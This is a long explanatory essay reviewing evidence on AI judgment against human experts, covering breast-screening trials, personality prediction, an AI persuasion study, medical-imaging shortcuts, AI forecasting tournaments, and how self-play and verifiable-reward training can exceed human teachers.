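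All these studies used written records. There is better evidence from real care for breast screening, where AI reads mammograms (breast X-rays). In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones, on which the AI had marked suspicious areas. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, in groups of almost equal size. With AI, they also did 44 per cent fewer readings.

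Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings is more informative, because these cancers suggest that screening missed something. In MASAI trial figures published in early 2026, this rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The results showed that AI-supported screening was no worse, but the difference was too small to show that it was better. Radiologists made the final decisions in both groups, so the trial supports using AI alongside them but does not show how it would perform alone.

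MAI-DxO has not yet been through such a test. Microsoft has announced a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and it will be compared with independent physicians.

### Predicting personality

Diseases leave physical traces, but Sotala suggested that machines might also find reliable cues in human behaviour, which Kahneman and Klein would have counted as hard to predict. He cited the precedent of weather forecasting, which was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a theory they could use to decide what to measure. Individual behaviour might likewise seem unpredictable only because people cannot process enough of the evidence.

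In 2013, Michal Kosinski and colleagues found that men who liked a Facebook page called "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" were more likely to be heterosexual. A psychologist would be unlikely to propose this as a cue. Liking one such page reveals very little, but a person may like hundreds, and a computer can add up the small hints.

In 2015 Wu Youyou, Kosinski and David Stillwell compared a simple statistical model with people's friends as judges of personality. Volunteers answered a 100-item personality questionnaire, and the model estimated their answers from the pages they had liked. Friends filled in a short questionnaire about them. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers, compared with 0.49 for the friends, so the model accounted for about 31 per cent of the variance and the friends for about 24 per cent. Spouses did about as well as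 the model.

This was an impressive result for such a simple method, but the comparison favoured the machine. Accuracy was measured against the volunteers' descriptions of themselves, and the model, unlike the friends, had trained on thousands of such descriptions. A friend who correctly saw that a volunteer was less generous than he claimed would have lost accuracy. The study supports Sotala's claim that people overlook useful cues. It offers weaker support for the idea that a machine could predict what a particular person will do, which is harder than matching their answers to a questionnaire.

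### Persuasion

Changing someone's mind is a more practical test of how well a machine can deal with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then was assigned to a text chat with an AI system or a human who tried to raise that rating. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards the participant rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

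The human persuaders were experienced and had strong incentives. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

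| Human persuaders | Number | Gain in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. No human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average. This comes close to the strict meaning of superhuman, though salespeople, negotiators and politicians did not take part and might have done better.

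Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to find out why the AI won. They let 43 of the debaters practise against it for two four-hour sessions and showed them what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters then made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI normally replied within a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished.

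The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in persuasiveness. The total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was getting facts wrong. A high correlation is not very surprising with only 13 averages, and the limits on speed and length had other effects, such as making participants feel less understood by the AI. But the experiment shows that the AI's lead depended on how much it could write.

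These findings don't fit well with Sotala's picture of a machine that detects patterns in people that humans miss. At human speed, the AI was about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters after coaching. It outperformed them mainly by producing a great deal of relevant material at once.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7. Claude gave facts about what a donation would achieve. The canvassers had to work in writing, which may have differed from the conversations they were used to, so the result does not show who would raise more on a doorstep.

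Most of the effect wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give. A single conversation with an AI seems unlikely to permanently change many people's politics. The effects of frequent conversations might add up, but these experiments did not test that. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, and getting a stranger to read long messages for 14 minutes may be much harder.

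### Shortcuts and changed conditions

Training keeps any cue that reduces error, even one that is irrelevant to the task, which researchers call a shortcut. John Zech and colleagues (2018) found a shortcut when they trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34 per cent of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, but only about 1 per cent from the other. The networks could identify almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from, which was itself a useful clue to whether it showed pneumonia.

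Identifying which hospital system an X-ray came from can help a program rank patients by their likelihood of illness, even if it uses no information about their lungs. Suppose two systems each supply 1,000 X-rays, and the program rates every patient from the first as more likely to be ill. The first has 340 sick patients and 660 healthy ones, and the second has 10 and 990. If one sick and one healthy patient are picked at random, the chance that the sick one comes from the first system and the healthy one from the second is 340/350 × 990/1,650, or 58 per cent, and the program ranks these pairs correctly. In another 41 per cent of cases, both patients come from the same system, so the program guesses and is right half the time. In total, it ranks about 79 per cent of pairs correctly.

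The clue is worthless at a new hospital. Zech's network ranked 93 per cent of such pairs correctly on new X-rays from the sites where it had trained, but only about 82 per cent on X-rays from a third site. It had evidently learned something about pneumonia too, but the 93 per cent figure overstated its ability. Testing a system on data from the same source as its training data cannot reveal this problem.

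Even a reliable cue can fail when conditions change. Hospitals buy new scanners, treat different patients or change how they keep records. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at a Michigan hospital. The program missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and was much less accurate overall than its developer had reported. MAI-DxO could face a similar difficulty in an ordinary clinic, where most patients do not have a rare disease. The journal cases included no healthy people, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who did not have one.

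People also adapt to new surroundings imperfectly, but their mistakes are usually easier to foresee. A person who can solve olympiad mathematics problems can almost certainly read a clock. According to the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported that leading models reached gold-medal standard at mathematical olympiads but read analogue clocks correctly only about half the time. This may be because advertisements usually show watches set to about ten past ten, so a model can learn what a clock looks like without learning to measure the angles of its hands. The Index describes models from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and it is unclear whether newer ones still have this weakness.

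## Simulating and forecasting events

When a war breaks out or a government tries a new policy, a forecaster may have no familiar pattern to rely on and so have to simulate how the situation would develop. Klein found that people can follow only a few causes at a time in their heads, and Sotala thought machines could follow many more. Much of his evidence came from a tournament in which volunteers estimated the probability of political events.

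### The Brier score

Tournaments need a way to grade probabilities because a forecast of 80 per cent is neither simply right nor simply wrong. The usual method is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it adds the squared errors in the probabilities given to "yes" and to "no". A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if it happens and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 2, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.5.

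Forecasters get the best (lowest) average score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 80 per cent of the time. Someone who says 80 per cent averages 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. Someone who exaggerates and says 100 per cent averages 0.40, and so does someone who cautiously says 60 per cent.

Some researchers count only one of the two squared errors, which halves every score and gives a scale from 0 to 1. Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare on either scale, because some questions are much easier than others.

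### The superforecasters

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Its volunteers answered questions such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union on a certain date, or whether North Korea would launch a new kind of missile. After a year, the researchers picked the most accurate 2 per cent, called them superforecasters and put them in teams with each other. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects they were asked about.

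In their first year, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.25, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 65 per cent every time. The other volunteers scored 0.37, equivalent to 57 per cent. At the end of the second year the superforecasters' score was 0.07, equivalent to 81 per cent. Sotala took this last figure from a 2014 paper by Mellers and colleagues. The change in score does not show how much the superforecasters had improved, because the questions had changed and they were now working in elite teams.

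Teamwork helped. Among volunteers with similar training, those in teams scored 0.05 to 0.10 better than those working alone in the first year, and 0.02 to 0.08 better in the second. The first-year gap between superforecasters and everyone else was only 0.12.

The superforecasters could forecast at least three times as far ahead as other volunteers without being less accurate, though accounts differ on the size of the gap. Sotala, following Tetlock's book, wrote that they were more accurate 300 days before an event than the other volunteers were at 100 days. The Hindustan Times, citing a 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues, gave the second figure as 60 days. The 60-day comparison was about discrimination, meaning how well forecasters separated events that would happen from those that would not. The Brier score also depends on whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall, which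 may explain the discrepancy.

A more famous claim, that superforecasters were about 30 per cent better than intelligence analysts who could read secret material, has weaker support. It comes from a newspaper columnist, who cited an unnamed participant in the project. When Sotala wrote, the intelligence agencies had neither confirmed nor denied the claim.

The superforecaster Bill Flack had to estimate whether investigators would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. He first checked whether polonium could still be detected after so many years, and concluded that it could. Then he listed the ways it might have got there. Israel might have poisoned Arafat, a Palestinian enemy might have done it, or someone might have contaminated the body later to frame Israel. For each possibility he asked what else would have to be true, such as whether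 Israel had polonium and would have risked using it.

An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose the three possibilities are independent, with chances of 15, 5 and 10 per cent. The chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 27 per cent. If a test would detect the polonium four times out of five, the chance of a positive result is about 22 per cent, whereas someone who considered only Israel would have estimated 12 per cent.

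### Sotala's argument about simulation

Sotala argued that a machine could do this kind of analysis on a much larger scale. A person who stops to read about polonium testing may lose track of the wider question. A machine could give each line of inquiry to a separate process while a main process combined the findings. Human teams can also divide the work, but each member has to read much of the same material, and they can share what they learn only as fast as they can write and read.

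He also thought that a machine could keep track of more causes and write out how they affect one another. To forecast whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production in 2014, one superforecaster weighed the country's financial reserves, its need for social spending and its rulers' doubts about controlling prices. He concluded that the answer "felt no-ish, 80%". He was right, but if he had been wrong, it would have been hard to tell which part of his reasoning to correct. In an explicit model, someone could find the faulty assumption and change it.

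Sotala believed that considering even slightly more factors could make forecasts considerably more accurate. He reasoned that superforecasters probably did not consider vastly more factors than other volunteers, since they spent only a few hours a day on many questions, yet they could predict events much further ahead.

This inference is weak because it isn't based on a count of the factors each group used. Superforecasters may have done better because they chose more relevant factors, weighed them more carefully or updated their forecasts more often. If so, a machine would gain little just by considering more factors. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites research on both sides. In one study, business students who considered more factors made better predictions about new ventures. But in an experiment, using a language model changed how broadly people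 thought about a decision without necessarily making their predictions more accurate. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, because the students who considered more factors may have been more able.

A longer simulation also has more steps that could be wrong. If each of six steps independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is only 53 per cent.

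### How an AI forecaster works

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that an AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a harness that guides it through a long research process. One question in a 2026 tournament was whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. The system might break this down into how many people were already ill, how the virus spreads and how long symptoms take to appear. It then searches for news and data on each point and discards anything old or irrelevant.

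Next, several language models read the material, and each gives a probability with its reasons. Developers often combine models from different companies because closely related models tend to make the same mistakes. The models may then debate the answer, or another model may read all their reasoning and produce a final forecast. Other systems just average the probabilities.

Many developers also correct the result for past overconfidence or underconfidence. Suppose that events a system rated at 80 per cent have happened 89 per cent of the time. A probability of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, and raising those odds to the power 1.5 gives 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. The developer can apply the same power to other forecasts. Some developers also set a maximum probability, such as 97 per cent, to limit the harm from misreading one question.

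*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, suggests which steps matter. Early on, using one of the best available models made the most difference. By autumn 2025 almost everyone used one, and the five best systems with elaborate harnesses led a simple version by about as much as models improve in nine months. Search is also vital, as one system's Brier score became 3.6 times worse when its developers switched search off in a live test. The evidence for staged debate is weaker, since small experiments in which one model played several characters found little or no benefit.

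These systems partly follow Sotala's plan by pursuing several lines of inquiry at once and writing down their reasons. But most of that reasoning is in ordinary prose, much like a superforecaster's notes, and it doesn't let someone change one factor and recalculate the rest, as an explicit simulation would.

### Testing on past questions

Developers can also backtest an AI forecaster, which means testing it on questions whose answers they already know while hiding everything published after a chosen date. This lets them try hundreds of changes without waiting months for each result. People can't retry a question this way because they can't forget what happened.

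Backtests are reliable only if information from after the forecast date is hidden from the model. The model may have learned the outcome during training, and telling it to pretend otherwise does not work well. Search results can also reveal the answer, for example if a website updates an old article but keeps the original date. Developers may then unknowingly make this worse, because changes that seem to improve accuracy may only help the system find leaked answers.

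When two forecasters' scores are close, a few leaked answers can determine which one comes out ahead. Phan and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system had beaten a crowd of human forecasters on 177 past questions, scoring 0.0934 to the crowd's 0.0952 on the scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. If a leaked answer reduces the score on a question from about 0.095 to zero, four leaks would be enough to produce that lead. Critics thought leakage was plausible, and an informal test on other questions did not reproduce the result.

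### Parity on ForecastBench

Tournaments avoid this problem by asking about events that have not happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Mellers advises, runs one called ForecastBench. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In October 2025, the best language model in the sample had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, on the same 0-to-1 scale. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that language models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

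They seem to have reached parity slightly earlier. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions. Its one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large would arise by chance 41 per cent of the time if the two were equally accurate. This is consistent with parity but doesn't prove it, let alone show that AI is better.

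The human forecasts in the comparison were also out of date. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters had answered questions only once, in July 2024. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute had to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and had hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally forecast and update as a team. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the volunteers' results support its point about teams. However, ForecastBench used the median of the superforecasters' answers, which is usually more accurate than one person's forecast.

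Another problem is that contestants can see the current market price, which is itself a forecast. One model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, found that 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after he allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Without the price, the institute's basic models did little better on these questions than answering 50 per cent every time. Those models could not search for news, so better systems would do better without the price. But Cassi's parity with the superforecasters on the market questions mainly means that both improved on the market by similar amounts.

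### The Metaculus tournaments

AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, the first time an AI had won. Hundreds of entrants forecast events over four months, and those who stayed closest to the right answer for longest earned the most points. This rule may favour a program that can update its forecasts at any hour. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, told reporters he had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

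The Hindustan Times noted that the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Metaculus makes a stricter comparison between a team of its Pros, whom it chooses for their record, and a team of the best AI systems. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros won.

| Season | AI team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
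| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the latest results, published in December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the Pros' lead was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), but four of the ten Pros individually beat every AI system. A team of all 274 systems did much worse than a team of the best ten, so adding forecasters helps only if they are good.

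Together, these results suggest that the best AI forecasters had roughly caught up with the best people by the summer of 2026, at least on questions that close within a few months, but had not clearly surpassed them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalled writing only a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thought they were close, although he also works with one of the AI companies in the Cup.

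Some developers point to their profits instead. One turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market. That result is hard to dismiss, but so many people bet that a few will make huge gains by luck, and those who lose rarely publicize their results.

### Predicting which ventures will raise money

The largest reported lead over people comes from a study by Csaszar and colleagues. They chose 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. All the forecasts preceded the results, so leakage was impossible. Each language model read 500-word summaries of two projects at a time and predicted which would raise more. It compared every pair in both orders, and these 870 comparisons produced a complete ranking.

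Csaszar and colleagues measured how well each ranking matched the real one, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relationship.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the real ranking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Best of three investors with business-school training | 0.45 |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 |

Gemini put 79 per cent of pairs in the right order. The paper reports 67 per cent for the best investor in the results but roughly 60 per cent elsewhere.

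The sample was only 30 projects, and the gap between Gemini and the best investor, though it looks large, fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.063). Gemini was also the best of about 20 models, so luck may have contributed to its score. In a repeat of the test with 26 other projects, the models scored somewhat lower, though Gemini remained among the strongest. The comparison was also uneven, because the investors ranked all 30 projects at once instead of comparing every pair, and each manager judged only three pairs. A language model had written the project summaries, which may have given other language models an advantage.

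The managers did much better at finding the big winners. Their combined top five raised 85 per cent of what the real top five raised, about as much as the better models' choices and far more than the best investor's 50 per cent. An investor who mainly wanted to find the few great successes might have done well to listen to the managers.

Adding human judgment to the best model made it less accurate. When Csaszar and colleagues combined Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. A standard formula helps to explain why. If two rankings have correlations of r₁ and r₂ with the truth and r₁₂ with each other, their average has a correlation of roughly

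(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2r₁₂)

The investors' rankings correlated with those of the top models at about 0.2 to 0.58. With r₁₂ = 0.58, the formula gives 0.67, which matches the reported result. With r₁₂ = 0.2, it would give 0.77, which is better than Gemini alone. A less accurate adviser can therefore still help, but only by noticing different things from the model. The study didn't test whether people and models would do better by discussing the projects.

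### Questions on which people may still lead

The most important gap in the evidence concerns forecasts several years ahead. The Hindustan Times reported that Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge at that range. Nobody has tested this properly, because good AI forecasters have existed for only about a year, and a backtest would need a model trained on nothing from the years being forecast. Evidence on superforecasters is also limited, since the comparisons above reach only 300 days ahead. People may seem to lead on long-range questions only because the evidence to show otherwise doesn't exist yet.

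The evidence is somewhat better for conditional questions, such as how the crime rate would change if a city cut its police budget. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

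Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone who has to make a decision. Cities might cut police budgets mainly when crime is already falling. A forecaster could then rightly predict less crime in cities that make cuts, even if the cuts themselves increase crime. A mayor needs to know what difference the cut would make, which means simulating the same city with and without it. Only one of those futures will happen, so there is no simple way to score the answer.

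## How a system can surpass the people it learned from

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict what people would write, which suggests that it can at best equal the people it imitates. A program that perfectly copied a mediocre chess player would copy his mistakes too, and training would penalise it for playing a better move than he did. On this view, systems built on human text should level off at about human ability.

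A perfect copy of one person could not surpass that person. But language models learn from millions of people, and developers now also train them in ways that do not depend on imitating anyone.

### Pooling what many people know

Suppose three chess players each find the best move in 60 per cent of positions, and their mistakes are independent. All three find it in 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent of positions, and exactly two find it in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent. The majority therefore finds the best move in 64.8 per cent of positions, more often than any player alone. With 101 such players, the majority finds it in about 98 per cent. If the players all make the same mistakes, the majority finds it in only 60 per cent, however many players there are.

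A model that imitates many players can take this kind of vote without anyone designing it to. Suppose 40 per cent of players choose the best move in some position and 30 per cent choose each of two worse ones. A well-trained model gives the three moves probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If it picks moves with these probabilities, it plays only as well as the average player. But developers can make it favour the likelier moves by lowering a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 0.1, the best move's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.9.

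*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training small networks on human chess games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only the text of the moves and the results, with no board, rules or player ratings. One network learned from players rated up to 1000, roughly beginner level, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500. Each then played 300 games against weakened versions of the chess program Stockfish.

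The first two networks reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature close to zero. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95 per cent against one rated 1000, so the first network was far better than anyone whose games it had seen. This advantage disappeared at higher temperatures. Much of the gain came from a small number of positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then give away a queen. But different players blunder in different positions, so the most popular move is less likely to be a blunder.

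The third network did not surpass the 1500-rated players in its data. Zhang and colleagues found that these players' moves were less varied, and suggested that there were fewer independent mistakes to cancel out. Alternatively, a small network that is never given the board position may be unable to get far beyond 1500, whatever data it learns from. The best human players are rated far above 1500. Zhang and colleagues warned that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it could find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

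People also share misconceptions, which a vote cannot remove. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what else a model can gain from many teachers. They invented facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew some of them, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. In one experiment, 100 experts each had only about 20 per cent of the facts right, but the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. The experts' wrong answers were scattered, so the right answer was usually the most common one even though most answers were wrong.

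In another experiment, the experts had specialities and wrote more often about what they knew, as lawyers comment on law more often than other people do. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, although each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. The model became less accurate when the experts wrote more about subjects they did not know.

The hardest questions required facts from two experts. For example, one might know which town a person was born in and another which country the town is in, while neither could name the person's country of birth. The model answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing rule. This rose to over 60 per cent when the model wrote down the intermediate fact before answering. Much scientific work connects things that different people know, so this result matters more for the question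 of superhuman ability than the voting experiments do. But the model still failed on many two-step questions, even though the invented world they described was much simpler than the real one.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that imitation would not keep AI at the human level. Developers train a model on almost all the text they can get, so it can plan with a broader range of knowledge than any person has. It can also use software tools, search through far more possibilities than a person can, and run as many copies at once. Breadth of knowledge could make a model better than any individual at problems that cross several fields, such as an illness that involves both the nerves and the immune system, though it would not make the model better than the best lawyer at law. Pooling many people's knowledge also cannot supply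 a skill or fact that neither appears in the data nor follows from it.

### Self-play in Go and chess

A program that learns from its own games isn't limited by the skill of a human teacher. The AI company DeepMind developed this approach for Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. Its program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and used no human games.

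AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network with two outputs. For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability, p, and estimates the outcome as a number, v, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

Before each move, the program searches 1,600 lines of play, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At each step along a line, it chooses the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average of v over the positions that the move has led to. U is proportional to p / (1 + N), where N is the number of times the search has already visited the move. Early on, the search favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, but U shrinks as N grows, and eventually most visits go to moves that have led to good positions. Each move's share of the visits gives a new set of probabilities, π. For example, if the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent, but the lines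 that start with it turn out well and it receives half the visits, its probability in π is 50 per cent.

The program plays both sides of a game, choosing moves according to π, until the rules decide the winner. For each position in the game, z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

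where the sum runs over all the moves. The first term penalises bad predictions of the winner. If v was 0.2 and the player won, it is 0.8², or 0.64. The second term gets smaller as the network's probabilities approach those from the search. The third, in which c is a small constant, discourages large weights, so that the network does not simply memorise particular games. After training, the network gives the move in the example a probability closer to 50 per cent. The next search starts from this better suggestion, produces better probabilities still, and the cycle repeats.

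The network still learns by imitation, but it imitates a stronger player, which is the same network aided by search. The rules of Go also provide an outside check, because a wrong estimate of who is winning eventually conflicts with the result.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, the match does not show how much learning from human games had limited the older program. In separate tests, two changes to the design each added about 600 rating points.

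AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same algorithm and design as AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human games. It had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. DeepMind trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, and it beat Master 89 games to 11.

| Program | Learned from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
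| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | 3,055 |

Silver and colleagues also trained a copy of the smaller network only to predict experts' moves. It started out much stronger and remained better at predicting what professionals would play, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. In this case, playing well had become a different skill from playing like an expert. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences of moves that people play in the corners, and later tended to play some that nobody had known. But it was slow to master the "ladder", a way of capturing stones that human players learn at the start.

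AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman skill in three days, but it played 4.9 million games in that time, or about 19 every second. If a game lasts about 200 moves, a single machine playing at the same speed per move would have needed 12 years, so roughly 1,500 machines must have been running at once. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would finish 182,500 games, so AlphaGo Zero needed about 27 such lifetimes of play.

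DeepMind then used almost the same method for chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in a program called AlphaZero. In December 2017, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. Critics said the first match's conditions had handicapped Stockfish. In a later 1,000-game match under fairer conditions, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

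In these games a computer can apply the rules exactly, play as often as it likes and always tell who has won. Hardly any paid work is like that, although some of it has answers a computer can check.

### Training language models with verifiable rewards

In the simplest case, a verifiable reward is 1 if a language model's answer matches the known solution, or if its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer, so in principle it could find methods that people have not used.

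Group relative policy optimization is a common way to train a model on these rewards. It compares several answers to the same problem. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. Training then makes the words of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, with a cap on how much one update can change. Right answers to hard problems count for more. If seven of the eight had been right, each would have had an advantage of only +0.38.

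If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem has a 0.99⁸, or 92 per cent, chance of failing all eight times. If its chance of solving the problem is one in a thousand, the figure is over 99 per cent. Self-play largely avoids this difficulty because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so both sides keep winning some games. With a fixed set of problems, developers have to find ones that are hard for the model but that it can sometimes solve.

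### Does this training add ability?

Since the model can learn only from right answers it already produces now and then, some researchers suspect that the training merely makes those answers more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If each answer independently has a probability p of being right, then

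pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 1 per cent, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 92 per cent. Training could raise one measure and lower the other, as an invented example with two problems shows.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
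|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model gives far more right answers, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they were trained from overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell steadily.

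Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models' success in mathematics came from lucky guesses, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. They read the reasoning behind right answers to some of the hardest problems. In one set, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and at least one of its solutions was sound for 24 of them. They concluded that the training had not given the models new ways of reasoning. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions did better than its base model at every number of attempts.

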